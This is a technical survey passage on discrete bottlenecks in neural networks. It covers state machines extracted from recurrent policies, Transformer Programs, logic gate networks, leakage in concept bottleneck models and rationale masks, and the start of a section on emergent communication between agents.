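A state machine has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Koul and colleagues build Moore machines, in which each state also has a fixed output, such as a button to press. Their bottlenecks turn a recurrent network's memory and observations into strings of −1, 0 and +1. They run the network many times and record the old memory, the observation, the new memory and the action at each step. Every distinct memory string becomes a state, every distinct observation string becomes a symbol, and the recorded steps fill in the table, except for combinations that never occur in these runs.

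This first machine is usually larger than necessary, because the network may store the same fact in several ways. Minimisation merges states that produce the same outputs for every possible future input. For example, Koul and colleagues trained a network to accept strings of 0s and 1s unless they contain three 0s in a row. With eight units in the bottleneck, the network used 17 memory strings. We can reduce them as follows.

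1. Put the states that accept in one group and the states that reject in another.
2. Some accepting states move to a rejecting state on a 0, because the string so far ends in two 0s. Give them their own group.
3. Some of the remaining accepting states move into that new group on a 0, because the string ends in a single 0. Split them off too.
4. Stop, because no symbol now separates two states in the same group.

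Four states remain, which is the smallest machine that can do the task.

| State | The string so far | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | does not end in 0 | accept | B | A |
| B | ends in one 0 | accept | C | A |
| C | ends in two 0s | accept | D | A |
| D | has contained three 0s in a row | reject | D | D |

Starting in A, the string 1001000 leads through A, B, C, A, B and C to D, so the machine rejects it.

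The same procedure made the machines for Atari games much smaller. For each game, the table gives the highest-scoring discrete version, or the one with the smallest machine if several tied.

| Game | Original score | Discrete score | States before and after minimising | Observations before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
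| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 → 6 | 1,921 → 27 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |

In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same state whatever the previous state was, so the machine needs no memory. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine ignores the screen, plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions. This is hard to notice by watching the game. Koul and colleagues did not work out what individual states and observations meant in any of the games.

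### Why the smallest machine may not be the clearest

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it hard to learn much more from minimised machines. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions but can merge states with different meanings. In a minimised Pong machine, for instance, four frames that look quite different to a person lead to the same state.

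They therefore kept the full machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow marked with the chain's length, and merged parallel arrows between two states into one. The remaining states are decision points, where the next step depends on the observation.

For Pong, this left one decision point, which the machine reached once per round. The images that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. To test whether the choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, redirected the machine to the most common remaining branch, and kept the change if the machine still scored as well. The Pong machine still scored 21 with no decision points left. They could remove every decision point in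 all seven Atari games they studied, so a fixed sequence of button presses could replace each policy.

This and the earlier reading of Pong, in which the machine needed observations but no memory, can both be true even though they seem to conflict, because these versions of the games have no randomness. If a game always unfolds in the same way, both the current image and a count of the steps taken show how far it has progressed. A machine can succeed using either, so its success doesn't show which one the original network relied on.

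The method gave more meaningful results on tasks with random starting positions. For balancing a pole on a cart, it produced a machine that earned the full score of 500 with four states and two decision points. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes right. But a machine for landing a spacecraft had 1,426 states, and pruning removed only 11 of its 195 decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed mostly through different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their method may be inadequate for these games, or that the networks may really have stored many separate routines.

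### Transformers that convert to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train a restricted transformer that software can convert into Python code. A Transformer Program replaces the residual stream with a list of named variables at each position. It has three types of component, and each component adds a new variable to the list. Most variables take one of k values, and the rest are whole numbers within a limited range.

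- **A copying head** compares two variables using a learned rule that pairs each value of one with a single value of the other. It copies a value from the nearest position that fits the rule, or from the first position if none fits.
- **A counting head** adds up the values at all the positions that fit.
- **A feed-forward block** looks up its output in a table indexed by two variables, which has k² rows if both have k values.

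Training determines which variables each component reads and what its rule or table contains. It uses Gumbel-softmax for these discrete choices and lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01. After training, each choice is fixed to its most likely option, and the resulting code computes exactly what the discretized network computes. Only the final classifier stays continuous. It adds up a learned weight for each variable and picks the answer with the highest total.

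The simplest example is a task in which letters and numbers alternate. Given a1b2b2a, the network should output 1, the number that followed "a" earlier. The network has two layers with one copying head each. In condensed form, the program it learned is:

```python
# Head 1: copy a token from another position
source = {1: 0, 2: 1, 3: 2, 4: 3, 5: 4,
          6: 5, 7: 6, 8: 7, 9: 0}
copied = [tokens[source.get(i, 0)] for i in range(len(tokens))]

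# Head 2: find the last token among the copies
last = len(tokens) - 1
matches = [j for j in range(last) if copied[j] == tokens[last]]
answer = tokens[matches[-1]] if matches else "unknown"
```

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by head 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The last token is "a". The second head finds "a" among the copied tokens at position 2 and returns the token there, which is 1.

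The first head generally copies the previous token, but position 9 copies from position 0 instead of 8. This is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter in this task, and the second head uses only the copies stored at number positions. The code shows this exception, which a description based on typical examples would probably miss.

### Where training fails

Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven tasks with inputs of up to eight tokens (16 for checking brackets). Their lowest accuracy was 75.7%, for listing the distinct tokens in an input from most to least frequent. When Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum length and the vocabulary size from eight to 16, Transformer Programs got worse by much more than ordinary transformers did. In the hardest case, they were over 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers.

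The cause appears to be the training rather than the restrictions. Reversing a string, for example, takes only two layers with one head each. The first head finds the end of the string, a feed-forward block subtracts the current position from the length, and the second head copies the token at the resulting position. This method works at any length, but training from random parameters on strings of up to 16 tokens got only about 24% of tokens right. Friedman and colleagues then set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. When they also trained either the second head's rule or its choice of variables, accuracy was between 14% and 40%.

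They also trained a program to find names of people, places and organizations in news articles. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small ordinary transformer. One head makes the label "location" more likely if the previous word belongs to a group that contains "at" and "In", which makes sense, but also "Saturday" and "match". The code shows exactly how the program uses the group, but a person still has to work out what the words in it have in common.

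*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes the method in three ways. As the temperature falls, training shifts from Gumbel-softmax to a function that can give unlikely options a weight of exactly zero. Copying heads can mix their fixed rule with a continuous score when the rule is uncertain, and counting heads receive information about position. On the frequency task, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On a harder counting task, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 91.8%, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% for the original method. The changes to the heads also bring continuous numbers into parts of the network that had been discrete.

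The gains may be hard to reproduce. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, implemented the three changes themselves and got an average of 65% of tokens right on the frequency task, compared with 82% without the changes.

### Recovering formulas from a trained network

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which is designed to yield shorter programs. Its variables are ordinary numbers, and only the choices of which variables to read and which position to copy from become discrete. Attention heads copy numbers between positions, and small feed-forward units combine two numbers at a time.

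After training, software tests whether each head follows one of two patterns: copying from a fixed distance back, or copying the largest or smallest recent value. The software also runs symbolic regression on each feed-forward unit, which is an automated search for a short formula that fits the unit's inputs and outputs. It then assembles the pieces and drops variables that have very little weight in the output.

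One network learned to compare each bit with the one before it and output 1 if they differ. With x for the current bit and p for the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

v = 3.57 (p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p.

Few people would recognize this as a comparison of two bits. Simplifying the expression did more to make it easy to understand than converting the network to code did. Multiplying it out and rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

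The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The lowest accuracy was 2%, on a simulation of a magnetic force. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, so the success rate does not cover such rules. They treated heads that fit neither pattern as noise, but report that these heads did not affect the final programs. The programs are also approximations fitted to the network's behaviour, whereas a Transformer Program's code matches its discretized network exactly.

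The same task can have several correct programs. A network trained to output the larger of two successive numbers usually computed it with a formula. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, the network instead learned an attention head that copied the larger number. An extracted program therefore describes one trained network and need not be the most natural way to do the task.

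### Wrong answers from accurate programs

Earlier work on Transformer Programs measured the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and also measured the share of answers that were entirely correct. The table gives results for the best model on six of the tasks. The wrong answers for addition come from later programs with better training.

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | A wrong answer |
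|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% | seven 4s: counted as six |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 3,3,3,3,3,3 → 1,3,3,3,3,3 |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.8% | 3,1,3 → 3,3,3 |
| Add, with letters marking the digits | 91.5% | 39.7% | 9 + 99 → 107 |
| List values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 1,3,4,3,4,4,4 → 4,4,1 |
| Add | 75.1% | 2.7% | 19 + 22 → 31 |

The counting program answered every test example correctly, but it returns six for an input of seven 4s. Although its counting code arrives at seven, the program can output only labels that appeared in the training data, and the highest of those was six. Someone who read only the counting code would conclude that the program answers this input correctly.

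Testing on a sample of inputs can easily miss errors like this. Lee and colleagues ran a second counting model on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values, and it failed on 42 of them. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from that set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. All the failures contained a value that occurred six or seven times, so the team added more such examples to the training data. Five retrained models then answered every input correctly.

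The program that lists values by frequency shows a less obvious problem. For the input 1,3,4,3,4,4,4, the second value in the answer should be 3. One component correctly counts four 4s, and the classifier turns this count into a score for each possible answer.

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 (correct) | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
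| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The correct count lowers the correct answer's score more than the wrong answer's, so the program outputs 4 a second time. The label "counts the 4s" is accurate, but it doesn't show how the count affects the answer, which depends on the classifier's continuous weights. The count also feeds into later steps, so the table doesn't show its full influence. A larger model, retrained on data with more ties, produced a program that output 4,1,1 instead, again partly because of how it used a correct count.

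Converting a network before training finishes can also produce a poor program. On addition, one partly trained network got 90.5% of answers right with smooth choices, but the program extracted from it got 14.2% right.

### Networks of logic gates

Felix Petersen and colleagues built networks out of logic gates in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Each unit receives two bits and applies one of the 16 possible gates, such as AND or OR. The connections are random and stay fixed, so training only determines which gate each unit applies.

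To make that choice trainable, the method replaces each gate with a formula that also accepts numbers between 0 and 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true, becomes a + b − 2ab. Zhang and colleagues recovered the same XOR formula from their bit-comparing network. The unit outputs the average of all the gates' results, weighted by learned probabilities. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, AND gives 0.72, OR gives 0.98 and XOR gives 0.26. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is about 0.71. After training, each unit keeps only its most likely gate.

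A small network of this kind is very easy to read. The second half of the spam filter, for example, needs three gates:

(b₁ AND b₂) OR (b₃ AND NOT b₁),

since "b₃ and not b₁" is itself one of the 16. Researchers at Google trained gates to control a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, and a network that learned to draw a checkerboard needed only six, one of them redundant.

Networks for harder tasks can have millions of gates, and someone who read every gate would still have to work out what groups of them do together. Because each gate has only two inputs, a concept that one neuron could represent may take many gates. Interpreting a large network therefore still requires people to find meaningful groups, much as before. They can now check any proposed group exactly, though, because the connections between gates are few and the values are only 0 and 1.

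### Is a long program easier to understand?

Friedman and colleagues raise this doubt about their own method. Their sorting program has 1,503 lines, or 635 after automatic clean-up, and a bracket-checking program has 9,975, or 892 after clean-up. These counts exclude the classifier's weights. The code often isn't an algorithm in the usual sense. In a shorter sorting program of about 300 lines, one head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones, and the classifier combines many such clues. Friedman and colleagues suggest reading programs for complex tasks as collections of separate features that each make sense. But a feature can make sense on its own and still push the answer the wrong way, as the frequency example shows. Lee and colleagues, whose two frequency programs each have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, could explain particular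 errors but not recover the full method.

One reply is that people can debug a program without understanding all of it. They can stop it at any line, inspect the variables and trace a wrong answer to its source, as Lee and colleagues did with the missing label. People can also inspect every number in a continuous network, but it has no named variables and no limited set of values to compare.

Another reply is that software can prove things about a program that nobody has read. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a state machine from a recurrent network using a method based on Koul and colleagues' bottlenecks. They combine the machine with a mathematical model of the environment and run a model checker, which tests whether a requirement holds, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. If the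 requirement fails, they either give the machine more memory or retrain the network on data based on the counterexamples. In one example, an agent has to move up and then down to reach its goal, but the places along the way look the same, so the machine needs two memory states to keep track of which move comes next. On standard planning problems, the method came within 2% of the best known values and handled much larger problems than traditional solvers. The proof covers the extracted machine and the environment model, so it is useful only if the machine replaces the network and the model is accurate.

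The time needed for a proof also grows quickly with input length. Lee and colleagues used the Z3 solver to search for wrong answers from a counting program. The search took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, including a start marker, and had not finished after eight hours for length eight. They then ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length eight. Of their final programs for the nine tasks, three passed every check on short inputs and six gave at least one wrong answer. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues instead translate programs in C-RASP, a simple language for computations that transformers can express, into a form that existing model checkers can handle. They also learn such programs directly from examples by local search, without training a network by gradient descent.

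All these checks need a precise statement of the correct behaviour, which is easy to write for sorting or addition. No such statement exists for deciding whether a word in a news article names an organization, so a solver can prove only narrower properties, such as that swapping one name for another never changes the label.

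## Checking whether codes carry more than their labels say

A program can give correct answers while its variables mean something other than their names suggest. This can also happen when people choose the names before training, as in the concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. The first half of the network predicts a list of named concepts, and the second half predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For photographs of birds, the concepts might include "black wings" and "pointed beak", and the answer is the species. The training images have labels for the concepts and the species.

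The first half estimates the probability that each concept is present. A soft model passes this probability to the second half, while a hard model rounds it to 0 or 1 first, so only the hard model has a discrete bottleneck. Developers can train the second half on the true concept labels (independent training), on the outputs of an already trained first half (sequential training), or together with the first half on the sum of the two losses (joint training).

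### How a score of 0.71 can reveal a species

Suppose "black wings" scores 0.71 for every crow and 0.74 for every raven. Both scores correctly round to 1, but the second half of the network can still separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.725. Someone reading the explanation would see "black wings" for both birds and could not tell why the answers differ. This is called leakage, because the score carries information that its label does not describe.

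Joint training rewards a model for using small differences in a concept's score to tell species apart. The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), so scoring crows at 0.71 instead of 0.74 raises that loss from 0.30 to 0.34, an increase of only 0.04. If the difference lets the model tell crows from an equally common species, it can reduce the loss on the answer by ln 2, or 0.69.

Sequential training also leaks information, even though the first half of the model is trained without the answers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were always absent and the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%. The concept scores still varied from image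 to image, and they followed the main direction in which the images differ. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) compared soft and hard concepts on several tasks where the concepts carry no information about the answer.

| Task | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|
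| Four clusters of points, concept unrelated to the answer | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Clusters of points, concept always absent | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even digits, concepts always absent | 67.3% | 50.5% |

The first task shows how this happens. The clusters lie at different heights, and the concept is whether a point is in the upper half. If, for simplicity, the score is the sigmoid of the height, the cluster centres have these scores:

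| Height | Soft concept | Hard concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

The hard concept leaves the answer at even odds, but the soft one identifies the cluster and therefore the answer.

### Hard concepts can reveal the answer too

An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues gives a reason to doubt Lockhart and colleagues' later conclusion that leakage comes solely from soft concepts and that rounding prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented meaningless concepts, each defined by a random flat boundary through the space of possible images. An image has the concept if it falls on one particular side of the boundary. They then used these concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even.

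| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each hard concept encodes which side of one boundary an image lies on, and several together narrow down its position. Images of the same digit tend to lie close together, so the second half can often predict the digit from a rough position. Good accuracy with hard concepts therefore doesn't show that their names are relevant to the task.

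In this experiment the hard concepts were the true labels, so they contained no other information. Predicted hard concepts could carry extra information in their errors. If joint training turned one concept out of 100 into a signal for a particular species, average concept accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Rounding doesn't remove the incentive to encode such signals, because builders can train through hard concepts with the straight-through estimator or Gumbel-softmax.

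### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the extra information about the answer in the soft concepts once the hard ones are known. With y for the answer, c for the hard concepts and ĉ for the soft ones,

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. In the four-cluster example, the hard concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer and the soft one leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. The random boundaries show a limit of this definition. True hard concepts have zero leakage by definition, however little their names have to do with the answer.

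To find where a model leaks, Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the hard concepts. They then test whether soft scores can split any of the tree's final groups further. Suppose one group holds 50 crows and 50 ravens, and asking whether "black wings" exceeds 0.725 splits it into one group of 40 crows and 10 ravens and another of 10 crows and 40 ravens. Uncertainty about the species falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so 0.28 bits leak there. A builder can then allow soft scores only where the hard concepts are not enough.

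A simpler measure, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts, or zero if that difference is negative. We can calculate the best possible accuracy for a task from Mahinpei and colleagues, which was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. When these concepts agree, which is half the time, they determine the answer. Otherwise, either answer is equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues estimate 83%, but a network they trained on the two true concepts got 75%.) Jointly trained soft models scored above 90%, which is at least 15 points higher. Each of the two concept scores also helped to predict the sign of the third number, which neither was supposed to represent.

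Other measures apply to single concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's representation carries more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. In inter-concept leakage, it carries more information about another concept than the true label does. Low scores can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one, but the second score is low because that model predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts.

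### Removing the extra information

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the name is wrong because training requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. In the worst case, a part could encode the whole image and still meet the requirement. The argument applies to continuous representations. Rounding limits the information that can pass through, but it doesn't guarantee that this information matches the label.

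Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls each part of the representation towards a value set only by its concept, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. To test it, they deliberately left some relevant properties unlabelled and measured how much information the representation carried about them beyond what the concepts provided. The table compares an ordinary soft model with the strongest penalty. The first column of results shows how much of the uncertainty about those properties the representation removed, as a share of the total.

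| Images | Unlabelled information, ordinary → penalized | Accuracy, ordinary → penalized |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% → 0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% → 0% | 100% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The collapse on the first two sets means that nearly all the ordinary model's success came from information outside the concepts. The penalty didn't damage the concepts, since the model still predicted them perfectly. On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little, so it doesn't always work.

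Lockhart and colleagues wanted to keep the model's uncertainty, a useful part of the soft score. They ran the first half of the model many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each predicted concept to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. On a task where uncertainty about the concept reveals the answer, accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary hard concepts to 95.2%. On the tasks with uninformative concepts, it stayed near 50%. But the average, like the soft score, is a number between 0 and 1, so a jointly trained model could probably learn to carry extra information in it.

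Espinosa Zarlenga argues against removing all leakage, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 concepts for the bird images, a model with very little leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. Another model, with 500 unlabelled numbers added to the bottleneck, got 73.3%. Its training included an extra loss that penalized wrong answers when its predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the low-leakage model's, and correcting them still improved its answers. The two models also relied on mostly the same concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same in both, about as many as in two training runs of the low-leakage model.

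This shows that a leaky model can use its concepts sensibly. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Whether that is true depends on what "explain" means. If the second half receives only 22 hard concepts, a reader can trace every answer to them, including the wrong ones. With 500 unlabelled numbers, nobody can trace the answers this way, and those numbers account for most of the 26-point gain. A builder who needs accuracy may reasonably accept this, but should keep the unlabelled part separate and report how much the answers depend on it.

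### Selecting the words a classifier may see

Rationales are another attempt to make a network's reasons visible. Here the bottleneck is a binary mask with one bit per word, and a classifier receives only the words whose bit is 1. In Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, one network selects words from a beer review and a second predicts the rating from them. Nobody tells the first network which words to select. The loss is

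(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches,

where a switch is a change between selected and unselected words. Selecting the third, fourth and fifth words of a ten-word review costs three words and two switches, while selecting the third, sixth and ninth costs three words and six switches, so the loss favours short phrases.

Gradients cannot pass through the selection, so Lei and colleagues trained the selector with a REINFORCE-style sampled estimator. For ratings of appearance, the selector chose 14% of the words, and 96% of these came from sentences that people had marked as describing appearance. A method based on attention weights reached 81%.

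Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the random bits with a distribution called HardKuma, which gives exact zeros and ones but still lets gradients through. It takes a uniform random number u and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), t = −0.1 + 1.2k, h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The network sets a and b for each word. With a = b = 0.5, u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06 and h = 0; u = 0.5 gives h = 0.58; and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.08 and h = 1. Only the middle value passes a gradient back to a and b, but the expected number of selected words has an exact formula that is smooth in a and b. Training uses this formula to steer the selector towards a chosen share of the text. At the same share of selected words, precision for palate ratings rose from 80.5% to 89.8%.

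A HardKuma mask isn't always binary, even after training. If a value between 0 and 1 is the most likely outcome for a word, the network uses the average value, so the word enters at partial strength. That strength can carry information, as a soft concept can.

### When the selection encodes the answer

Even a strictly binary mask can encode the answer in the positions of the words it selects. The beer reviews average 145 words, which allows about 2¹⁴⁵ masks, and the selector reads the whole review before choosing one. It could select a word near the start of every good review and near the end of every bad one. The classifier could then tell them apart by the word's position alone, but a reader would assume that the word itself mattered.

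Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with L2X, a method that selects the important pixels of an image. L2X still reached 96.0% accuracy when it could reveal only one pixel of a handwritten digit. With 784 pixels and ten digits, the choice of pixel can easily encode the digit. They also proved that when the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, such methods best satisfy their training objective by selecting at most one feature. A penalty on the number of selected features, meant to keep explanations simple, therefore favours encoding the answer in the selection.

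The selector can also hide a feature that matters. In the spam filter, b₁ decides whether the verdict copies b₂ or b₃. A selector could use b₁ to choose which of the other two bits to reveal, and the classifier could copy that bit, so the explanation would leave out b₁. On artificial data with such a deciding feature, three methods that train the selector and classifier together selected that feature only 24% to 62% of the time.

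To detect the problem, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Random masks carry no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. They then use it to score the selector's choices. Their method, REAL-X, trains its classifier in the same way and uses REBAR gradients to train the selector.

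| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% is probably not exact, because the evaluator was trained on random masks that reveal about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never just one. But the value of a single pixel could not identify digits with close to 96% accuracy.

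For text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained a new network to predict a rationale model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words. On film reviews with two possible verdicts, its accuracy was 69% for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, which trains the selector and classifier separately. On short film-review sentences, its accuracy was 63% for HardKuma and 52% for FRESH.

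Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the classifiers used the pattern. A mask also reveals the length of the text, which may help to predict the decision. A second test partly addresses this by comparing how well simple counts, such as commas, capital letters and length, predict the decision when taken from the selected words and from the full text. On news articles, the counts predicted HardKuma's decisions 48% of the time from the selected words and 41% from the full text, so selection made these superficial clues more informative.

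Jacovi and Goldberg describe another failure that no test of the mask would reveal. The selector may base its prediction on one phrase, then pass on a different phrase that leads the classifier to the same prediction. The selected words look sensible and the classifier does use them, but they aren't the words the selector based its prediction on. Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting words as evidence and checking that those words lead to the same prediction.

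### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to compare soft and hard accuracy. The builder rounds the concepts, retrains the second half of the model on the rounded values and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy would fall partly because the second half had not been trained on rounded values. A large fall suggests leakage, but some of it may come from losing legitimate information about uncertainty. Comparing the model with a predictor trained on the true concept labels gives a second estimate of leakage.

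Another check, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model with the same settings. The labels keep their frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the images or the answers. If the retrained model is more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, it is getting information about the answers from something other than the concept labels. This tests the design and the training method, so a model that passes could still leak information when training can build on informative concepts.

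Another check is to change a single code and see how the answer changes. Setting "black wings" to 0 should change the answer in the way the label suggests, and correcting a wrong concept should usually make the answer more accurate. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in ordinary soft models sometimes increased the error, which suggests that the original scores carried information beyond their labels. Soft concepts can also be tested by changing a score without changing its rounded value. If moving "black wings" from 0.71 to 0.74 changes the answer from crow to raven, the score carries more than its label. However, passing these tests doesn't rule out leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 unlabelled numbers also responded well to corrections.

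The last check is to train a new predictor on the codes alone. If it does much worse than the full network, the network is probably using a route around the bottleneck. If it does well, the codes contain the answer, but not necessarily in the form their labels describe. Jethani and colleagues make this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains a classifier on the selected features, because the new classifier can learn the same hidden signals as the old one. The check therefore also needs a second predictor, trained on the labels. For a learned codebook, an evaluator labels new inputs using the codes' written descriptions, without looking at which codes the network assigned, and the second predictor uses those labels to predict the network's answers. If the codes predict those answers much better than the labels do, the descriptions omit something the network uses.

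## Discrete messages between agents and between steps of reasoning

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the codes before training starts, but two networks can also develop a code between themselves without anyone naming it. Researchers study this with signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One network, the sender, sees an object and sends one or more symbols. A second network, the receiver, gets the symbols and several candidate objects, and must pick the one the sender saw. Both networks earn a reward if the receiver picks correctly.

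Researchers call these networks agents. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, argues that a continuous channel would turn the two agents into one large network, so the discrete bottleneck makes them separate. Agents that succeed using a discrete channel might seem to have invented something like words, which people could learn.

### Training the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of training agents to send one-bit messages. In the first, sending a bit is treated like any other action, and each agent learns from the reward which actions to choose. In the second, messages are continuous during training, so gradients can flow from the receiver back to the sender, and the messages become bits only when the trained agents are used. Noise on the channel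 limits how much information a continuous message can carry during training, to about one bit when the noise has a standard deviation above 2.

In one game, two agents each see a handwritten digit and have to guess the other's digit after receiving four one-bit messages. Agents trained with gradients developed a four-bit code for the ten digits, while those trained on reward alone failed to learn. Learning is difficult because the sender and receiver have to learn together. Until the receiver responds sensibly to messages, every message can earn the same average reward, so the sender can't learn which one to send.

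Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used longer messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The sender described a photograph, and the receiver had to find it among 128. They compared REINFORCE, which learns only from the size of the loss, with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and ended with less successful agents, except when messages had only one symbol. They suggest that in this easier case, an unbiased gradient estimate matters more than a low-noise one.

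Straight-through Gumbel-softmax also converged faster when messages could be longer, even though the agents then had far more possible messages to search. Its bias did little harm here. After 400 updates, the estimated gradient was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time. The fully smooth version was less suitable because its success rate dropped by up to 20% when the messages became discrete.

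The best estimator depends on the game, as Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) found in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*. In one game, five agents each receive a number from 0 to 255 and must say whether all the numbers are the same. The plain straight-through estimator came close to the maximum reward after 5,000 training iterations, while methods that add noise took more than 60,000 to reach their highest reward.

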